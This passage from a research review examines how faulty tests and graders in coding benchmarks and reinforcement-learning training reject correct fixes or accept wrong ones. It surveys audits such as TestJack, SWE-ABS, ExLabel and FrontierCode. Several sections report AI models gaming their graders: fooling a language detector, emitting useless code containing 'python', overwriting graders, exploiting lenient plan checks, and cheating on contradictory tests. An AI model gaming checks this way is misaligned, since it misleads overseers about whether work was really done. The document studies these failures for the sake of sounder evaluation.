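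*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied how a checker's consistent errors affect training by training models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that made the checker's language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with an accurate checker.

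This checker resembles an overly specific test because it enforces a requirement unrelated to correctness. The models discovered the requirement by trial and error. But the checker applied the same rule to every problem, while hidden tests require a particular function name in one task and the string `"0-0-0"` in another. A model that trains on pylint-4551 several times may learn to write `get_annotation`, but that won't help it with django-16667.

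False acceptances did more harm in these experiments. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write useless code and ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude from such results that the damage depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and trigger it again.

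Ordinary false rejections still make training less effective. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected maths answers, 38.5% of which were correct. Most of these used unexpected formatting, notation or language. Correcting such rejections during training raised the model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

### Training on audited coding tasks

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real software tasks. They audited SWE-Gym, a training collection of 2,438 tasks built much like SWE-bench. Two language models rated every check in the FAIL_TO_PASS tests. If either model suspected that a check would reject a correct fix, coding agents had to write such a fix and run the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a fix that at least one of the models considered to be based on a reasonable reading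 of the issue.

By this standard, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks judged (55%) have tests that reject correct fixes. The true share may be somewhat lower, because when two of the researchers examined 45 flagged checks without knowing the verdicts, they both agreed in only 33 cases that neither the description nor the code specified what the check required.

Repairing the descriptions gives better evidence that the faults are real. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to a description, the model they later trained passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. On the task moto-4846, adding one sentence raised its passes from zero to seven.

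These faults are most common in tasks that look too hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks the model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves. *LEGO-RL* (2026), for example, kept only tasks that a model solved one to three times in four tries. Dropping never-solved tasks saves computing time, but the model wasn't learning anything from them, good or bad. A filter that drops only those tasks keeps a task with one pass in eight, like the example above, which rewards the model for a lucky guess at a name. Zhang and colleagues found that faulty tasks of this kind supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts that changed the model, with or without the filter.

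They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set and 10,240 attempts in each run. The models trained on audited tasks outscored those trained on the original tasks by 2.4 percentage points on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and by 2.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Replacing only the never-solved tasks did not improve scores on average.

This is the best available evidence that unfair tests make training worse. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro V2 is especially useful evidence because engineers had already repaired many of that benchmark's descriptions. The original training set was also cleaner than a typical one, since Zhang and colleagues had excluded tasks whose descriptions annotators rated underspecified.

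Some of the gain may instead have come from practice on harder tasks. The two sets had almost the same pass rate before training, but an unfair test can lower the pass rate of an easy task, so the audited tasks were probably harder. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had rewritten descriptions, so the result mainly shows the value of replacing faulty tasks, not of repairing them.

The audit also found that about a quarter of the distinct fixes that passed were wrong. New tests caught a quarter of those wrong fixes, but using them in training made no detectable difference to scores on new tasks. This result differs from that of the "python" experiment, possibly because wrong fixes to hundreds of different bugs share no trick that a model could learn.

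### Filtering before training

Auditing every check takes a lot of work, so the makers of training collections usually rely on filters that take less. *SWE-rebench V2* used three language models to rate each issue text with a version of OpenAI's annotation rubric, and kept a task only if all three rated the text adequate. This cut the collection from 41,349 tasks to 33,049. A model also listed the functions and classes that the tests use, with their names and inputs.

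The list would fix pylint-4551 because the solver would learn about `get_annotation` from it, but it wouldn't include the exact warning in scikit-learn-14520. The filter on issue texts is also lenient. When tested against OpenAI's human labels, a single model with the chosen instructions flagged only 10% of the issues that annotators had marked as underspecified, though 83% of its flags were correct. Three models should catch more, since any one of them can remove a task.

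A model also labels the remaining tasks for known problems, such as names that appear only in the tests. In a small comparison, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of clean tasks within three tries but only 4% of labeled tasks, so the labels identify tasks that yield little reward. The team didn't train a model with reinforcement learning on filtered and unfiltered tasks, so it is not known how much the filter helps.

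*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) applied a stricter filter to three existing collections. An agent wrote alternative fixes and scored them to check whether the tests matched the issue. It could rewrite an issue to state what the tests required, but it couldn't change the tests. Of 21,099 candidate tasks, 7,500 passed the filter, including 1,233 with rewritten issues.

Liu and colleagues report that this filtering improved scores on new tasks when they changed only the training data. In their headline results, a four-billion-parameter model scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on one unfiltered collection and 65.0% after training on the filtered tasks. Both versions scored 38.3% on the original SWE-Bench Pro. The size of the benefit is less clear from these results because the filtered set also drew on two more collections. Liu and colleagues also found that strengthening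 weak tests helped. Zhang and colleagues did not find this, and they note that the Arctic-SWE comparisons rest on single runs.

The largest reported gain comes from ExLabel, the labelling program in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*. ExLabel first labels tasks that people have already labelled. It compares each of its labels with the human one and writes a short lesson, such as a warning against tests that require unstated details. For each new task, it looks up the most relevant lessons.

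Retrieved lessons helped ExLabel on django-15869, where the test requires the exact text of a deprecation warning. Two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, found that other Django tests also check exact warnings and concluded that the test was fine. They were right about how Django's developers write tests, but a solver still isn't given the wording. ExLabel retrieved a lesson about over-specification and flagged the task.

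To see whether the filter helps training, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt 5,000 tasks from the first SWE-rebench collection. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base to imitate the attempts that passed.

| Filter | Passing attempts used | Resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,309 | 54.4% |
| A language model without lessons | 1,424 | 51.0% |
| SPICE | 582 | 57.6% |
| ExLabel | 1,087 | 66.2% |

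ExLabel's filter raised the resolve rate from 54.4% to 66.2%, a gain of 11.8 percentage points, while using fewer than half as many attempts. The paper's figure of 21.7% is this gain as a percentage of the starting rate.

The model was trained to imitate passing attempts and never saw the failed ones, so unfair tests couldn't train it to avoid correct fixes, as they could in reinforcement learning. They could do harm only by filling the training set with attempts that passed because of a guessed or remembered hidden detail. ExLabel also removes tasks with weak tests, whose passing attempts may be wrong, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing those tasks from the effect of removing tasks with unfair tests.

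The choice of benchmark may also make ExLabel look better than it is. SWE-bench Verified has unfair tests too, and ExLabel was trained partly on the human labels that OpenAI used to select the benchmark's tasks. ExLabel would therefore tend to keep training tasks that resemble the benchmark. A similar gain on SWE-Bench Pro V2 would be stronger evidence.

Filtering doesn't always help, either. When the language model without lessons filtered the tasks, it removed 2,140 of the 5,000, and the model trained on the rest performed slightly worse than one trained without filtering.

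### Do unfair tasks teach models to hunt for the grader's expectations?

An overly specific test rewards a solution that matches the developers' choice, however the model produced it. Training could therefore strengthen whatever behavior led to the match, such as recalling the developers' choice from memory or covering several possible names at once. In pylint-4661, the test would reward an attempt that ignored the folder the user asked for.

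Direct evidence is missing, however. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found no studies that trained models on agent tasks to measure the effect of grading errors. The two later studies of coding agents focus on other effects. None of Zhang and colleagues' four research questions concerns gaming. Liu and colleagues warn that weak tests create opportunities for reward hacking, but the benefits they report are higher scores on new tasks.

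The indirect evidence is mixed. The model that switched to Chinese shows that training can teach a model to satisfy a grader's unstated rule, at least when the rule is always the same. Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments in which models could overwrite their own grader, and did so most readily when honest work rarely earned a reward. Unfair tests also make rewards for honest work rarer, but the comparison is loose because an agent working on a SWE-bench task can't overwrite tests that it doesn't have.

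*RLPE* (2026) gives a small counterexample, in which training did not teach a model to exploit an underspecified task. The model learned to write advice for another model, the solver, which had to rearrange stacks of blocks. The task didn't say whether the plan had to be short, and the grader accepted long ones. Some other advisor models exploited this by telling the solver to put every block on the table and start again, and one wrote that "extra moves cost nothing". The trained advisor never found this trick, and many of its prompts asked for short plans. The researchers noticed the ambiguity only after training.

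Zhang and colleagues have released their training sets, so other researchers could test fairly cheaply whether unfair tasks encourage gaming. They could train one model on the original tasks and another on the audited ones, then give both the contradictory tests from ImpossibleBench. If the first model cheated more often across several training runs, that would be direct evidence that they do.

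## Can a grader accept every correct fix and still reject wrong ones?

Nobody has yet shown that a grader can accept every correct fix and still reject wrong ones across a whole benchmark. Tests written for a benchmark seem to reject fewer correct fixes than tests taken from pull requests, but they still accept many incomplete fixes. Graders that rely on a language model or a human reviewer can allow for more kinds of solution, but their verdicts are harder to repeat and check.

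### Tests that are too weak

A fix can pass the hidden tests with much of the requested feature missing. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from the music server Navidrome, the description requires a new database column to store the paths of each album's image files. The only graded test checks whether the scanner finds `cover.jpg` in a folder. GPT-5.6-sol wrote the scanner code but never created the column, so its fix passed even though the program had nowhere to store the paths. Some of Navidrome's existing tests fail on this fix because the column is missing, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

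Yao and colleagues found this fix with TestJack, which audits fixes that have already passed. A language-model agent gets three copies of the project: one with the fix under review, one with the reference fix and one with no fix. It splits the description into requirements, notes which ones the hidden tests check, and looks for any requirement that the reviewed fix violates. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the reviewed fix and pass on the reference fix. A second agent discards the test if the description doesn't call for the behaviour it checks. If any test remains, the reviewed fix counts as wrong.

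| Benchmark | Passing fixes audited | Fixes that violated a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon | 83 | 25 (30.1%) |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) |

The total mostly reflects DeepSWE, a newer benchmark that supplied 63% of the fixes. The description implies some of the violated requirements rather than stating them.

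*SWE-ABS* reports a much higher rate for SWE-bench Verified. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing fixes collected from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

SWE-ABS strengthens the tests for each task before looking at any agent's fix. A language model first writes extra tests, including some for code that the reference fix affects but the existing tests never run. The model then writes wrong fixes that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each one behaves differently from the reference fix. If it does and the current tests miss it, the model writes another test to catch it.

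The two studies examined different agents, which may explain part of the gap between 7.6% and 19.8%. They also judge fixes by different standards. TestJack derives its tests from the description and uses the reference fix only to check them, while SWE-ABS defines correct behaviour largely by the reference fix.

In the main example in *SWE-ABS*, django-10973, the solver has to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses a text password, while the stronger test also uses other types, such as an integer, and rejects 25 fixes that leave out the conversion. Those fixes would crash on a numeric password, but the issue asks only for the new way of passing the password, so a strict reader could call the stronger test overly specific.

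### Strengthening and loosening tests

SWE-ABS includes a step that finds tests tied too closely to the reference fix and makes them more general. The researchers then checked the results by hand and found that 53 of the 500 tasks still had such tests. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests reject 1,683 fixes, or 15.2%.

So a process designed to catch wrong fixes led to correct ones being rejected in about one task in ten, despite a safeguard against this. Loosening tests can let wrong fixes pass, and Aggarwal and Hu's loosened test for pylint-4661 does accept some wrong folders.

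Reducing one error doesn't always increase the other. In django-11790, a test of the login form's HTML accepts a limit stored as text and still rejects a form with no limit. In the Navidrome task, a test that the database has the new column would catch the incomplete fix without favouring any particular implementation. These tests work because it is clear what a correct fix must do. When the description leaves that open, no test of the disputed behaviour can be fair to every reasonable reading.

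### Tests written for the benchmark

Datacurve, a company that produces training data for coding models, released DeepSWE in May 2026. Its 113 tasks are based on 91 open-source projects, but engineers invented them for the benchmark instead of taking them from pull requests. Epoch AI notes that agents work without internet access and that the solutions never became part of the projects, which limits what models could have learned from training.

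Because the tests don't come from a pull request, their writers can concentrate on behaviour that a user of the code would observe. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), the write-up of a talk by a Datacurve engineer, illustrates this with an invented function, `runHook`, which runs whatever function the caller gives it. One test gives it an ordinary function and checks that the function runs. Another gives it a slow function and checks that `runHook` waits for it to finish. The solver can organize the code inside `runHook` in any way, but the tests call `runHook` by name, so the solver must be able to learn that name from the description or the codebase.

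Datacurve compared its tests with those of SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and asked a language model to judge whether each fix solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* gives the results:

| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fix graded as failed | 24% | 1.1% |
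| Wrong fix graded as passed | 8.5% | 0.3% |

Datacurve gives slightly different figures for SWE-Bench Pro, 25% and 8%. Both pairs add up to about a third, the share of all attempts that VentureBeat says the tests misjudged, so the percentages seem to be shares of all attempts. The share of *correct* fixes that the tests rejected would be higher. For example, if half of the attempts passed, 65.5% of them were correct (50 − 8.5 + 24), and the tests rejected 37% of those.

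The 24% false-rejection rate looks high. OpenAI's audit and the later repairs both suggest that 19–25% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro have tests that are unfair to the solver. For 24% of all attempts to be false rejections, nearly every attempt at those tasks would have to be correct and still fail. But 30 tasks is a small sample, and false rejections tend to cluster within tasks. If we treat the sample as 30 independent observations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 41%.

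Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the outcome and used a language model as the judge. According to the write-up of Shi's talk, the audit measures how often the judge and the tests disagree, not how often the tests are wrong. If both fail to catch the same missing requirement, they agree and the audit records no error.

Language models can be poor judges of finished code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked models whether implementations were correct without telling them who had written the code. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Datacurve's judge had a different task and may have been more accurate, but this result is a good reason not to assume its verdicts are correct.

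TestJack found a violated requirement in 43.5% of passing DeepSWE fixes. By contrast, a false acceptance in 0.3% of all attempts would mean that fewer than 1% of passing fixes are wrong, because about 46% of the attempts that Yao and colleagues considered had passed.

Part of the explanation is probably how hard each audit looked. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro, so there are many places to make a small mistake. Suppose a task has 20 requirements that the tests don't check, and a fix meets each one with a probability of 97%. The chance that it violates at least one is

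1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

A judge who asks whether the fix solves the problem might approve most of these fixes, while an agent that looks for violations would reject nearly half. TestJack is better evidence for the narrower claim that DeepSWE's tests miss requirements, because it backs each verdict with a test that other people can run. The requirements still depend on how language models interpret the description, and some of those interpretations are debatable. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this for one SWE-Bench Pro task. The fix in that task always reports one failed deletion, however many there were, but the description's example mentions "one failure".

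Yao and colleagues also found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 descriptions (26%) are underspecified. In one task, the solver has to add a flag, `is_following_end`, for a log window in Textual, a library for building text-based applications. The window can scroll automatically as new lines arrive. From the description, the flag could mean either that the window is showing the end of the log or that it is showing the end *and* automatic scrolling is on. The reference solution uses the second meaning, but all 30 passing fixes that the researchers examined use the first.

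This ambiguity didn't cause any of the 30 fixes to fail, because DeepSWE's tests check the flag's starting value only when automatic scrolling is on, and in that case the readings give the same value. The 29 descriptions are therefore not evidence that DeepSWE rejects correct fixes, but they show how easily strengthening the tests could introduce that fault. TestJack's own test for the flag follows the reference solution and fails all 30 fixes, so Yao and colleagues don't count those failures against the fixes.

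A reduced version of TestJack shows the same danger on a larger scale. It audits only a few fixes for each task, then runs the resulting tests on the rest. On DeepSWE it rejected 1,822 of the 2,848 passing fixes, but the full audit had rejected only about half of those. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified descriptions.

DeepSWE therefore seems to have made real progress on false rejections, though the 1.1% figure comes only from its maker's own audit. TestJack can't confirm it, because it examines only fixes that passed. DeepSWE also gives up the easy supply of ready-made tasks that pull requests provide. Datacurve has published the tasks, which lets outsiders find these problems but means future models may see the answers in training.

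### Tests that adapt to each fix

In Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench, released in June 2026, a "validation agent" writes some of the tests after the solver has finished. It follows an expert-written recipe for what to check and writes behavioural tests that suit the submitted code. The benchmark can therefore request the Google Books feature in a short chat message that names no functions. If one solver calls the new function `fetch_google_book` and another calls it `query_google`, the validation agent can test either.

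This removes the most common reason for rejecting a correct fix, but it makes the grader harder to check. TestJack can confirm that a new test is sound by running it on the reference fix. But a test that calls `query_google` won't run on the reference fix, which has no such function, unless somebody first translates the names. An agent that bases its tests on the submitted code might also accept that code's mistakes as intended behaviour, though the expert recipes should help prevent this.

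Grading is also less repeatable, because the tests may differ between two solvers or between two gradings of the same fix. Running an agent for every fix also costs more than running a fixed set of tests. TestJack does a similar job, and its reported savings imply that a full audit of 2,931 fixes from three benchmarks would cost about $26,000, or $9 per fix.

Besides passing the tests, a solution must meet thresholds for code quality, length and how well it follows the project's practices. Snorkel AI says that the tests can check important practices that the instructions don't mention. This is realistic, since engineers have to learn a project's habits, but it deliberately brings back unstated requirements. They are fair only if a solver could find them in the code. The best agent on the maker's leaderboard scored 24.0%, but we can't tell from that score how many of the failures were the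 validation agent's mistakes.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Devin's maker, Cognition, uses a more limited kind of adaptation. For complex tasks, a language model edits the existing tests to match the names and wording in the submitted code, then runs them. Because the model starts from tests that have already been reviewed, it is less likely to invent or omit a requirement. However, it may also edit the submitted code to make it fit the tests, and could accidentally fix a bug that the tests should catch.

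### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition's and Snorkel AI's benchmarks both grade the quality of the code as well as whether it works. One way to judge quality is to ask a project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

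The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' scores by this baseline, so if maintainers would merge a model's fixes for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their SWE-bench scores, and about half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

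Maintainers found that some of those fixes didn't resolve the issue or broke other code. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and those may have been correct. So the result doesn't mean that half of the passes were false acceptances. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually get to revise their work after a review.

The main weakness of grading by maintainer review is that it can reject correct fixes. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that had already been merged. If all of those fixes were correct, the maintainers wrongly rejected about a third of them, more than most hidden tests would. Reviewing old versions of the code without the usual automatic checks probably made this worse. But reviewers also differ in what they insist on, and paying maintainers to review every new model's fixes would be slow and expensive.

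METR also had maintainers review 31 fixes that had *failed* the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid fix among these in only one task (3.7%). This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, in which up to 35% (1,331 of 3,838) of all failed fixes from 30 leading agents passed loosened tests. METR's sample is small, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only about 19%.

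Several things could explain the difference. A fix has to meet a higher standard for a maintainer to merge it than it does to pass a loosened test. METR's models were also weaker on average than the 30 leading agents, so more of their failures were probably real. And the maintainers came from three projects, none of them Django, which supplies many of the known examples of overly specific tests. METR's result suggests that most failures may be deserved, but the study is too small to show that overly specific tests are rare.

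FrontierCode is meant to turn a maintainer's judgement into a grader that anyone at Cognition can rerun. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They listed the "blockers" that would stop them from merging a change, such as a failed test or edits to unrelated files. A solution passes if it clears every blocker. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, also grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them.

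Each author also has to test their own grader in two ways. First they write a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and try to make it pass. Then they write a correct solution that differs from the reference and check that it doesn't fail. Many benchmarks skip the second check, which would have exposed the `get_annotation` requirement in pylint-4551. But this check covers only one alternative solution, as do the blind attempts at repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

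One of Cognition's examples shows how merge-based grading changes what counts as correct. The task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it wherever a program prints a warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the same output. The user sees the same text either way, but the solution fails a blocker. Lu and colleagues explain that if somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the message would be split between two places.

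This is a sensible reason for a maintainer to ask for a change. But the description doesn't mention long warnings, and a test of behaviour would accept the solution. The rejection is therefore false if "correct" means doing what the description requires, but justified if it means being ready to merge. FrontierCode scores are lower partly because the benchmark requires more, so we can't compare them directly with SWE-bench resolve rates.

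The evidence for FrontierCode's accuracy also comes from its maker, Cognition, and it isn't clear exactly what the company measured. Lu and colleagues say in one place that the benchmark has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors. A false positive is a wrong fix that passes, so a grader could lower that rate just by being stricter. Misclassification errors would also include correct fixes that fail. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't audit them as they did DeepSWE's. Epoch AI's page on a later version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

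This approach also takes far more work. At 40 hours per task, 150 tasks take at least 6,000 hours, more than twice the estimated time OpenAI's annotators spent on their whole review of SWE-bench.

### Letting the agent ask

A developer unsure how to fix django-16667 could ask what the method should return for an oversized year, but SWE-bench doesn't allow such questions. If it did, and somebody answered `"0-0-0"`, the hidden test would be fair without any change to the issue or the test.

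When Zhong and colleagues let agents hand contradictory tasks to a human, GPT-5 used this option and cheated far less. The experiment measured whether agents would stop, but it didn't test whether an answer from the human would help them write a better fix.

Cuadron and Gupta tested another kind of outside help: telling agents when their work had failed verification. They gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. Without this help, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average. When they were told of each failure and given one chance to repair their work, they completed 59%. They fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when also told which test had failed.

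This kind of feedback is only as fair as the tests behind it. In pylint-4551, an agent whose diagrams were correct would learn that its work had failed, and might change code that was fine. If the message named the missing function, the agent could pass by adding `get_annotation`, but it would be fitting its code to the grader. The answer to a clarifying question, by contrast, can come from someone who knows what the user wants and hasn't seen the tests.

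It is hard to decide who should answer the agent's questions. People are expensive and don't always give the same answer. A language model given the reference fix is cheaper, but it may reveal the solution, and an agent could learn to keep asking until it does. Prepared answers are the easiest to reproduce, but a benchmark author who can predict a question could put the answer in the issue description. Leaving it out would still test whether the agent notices that it needs to ask.
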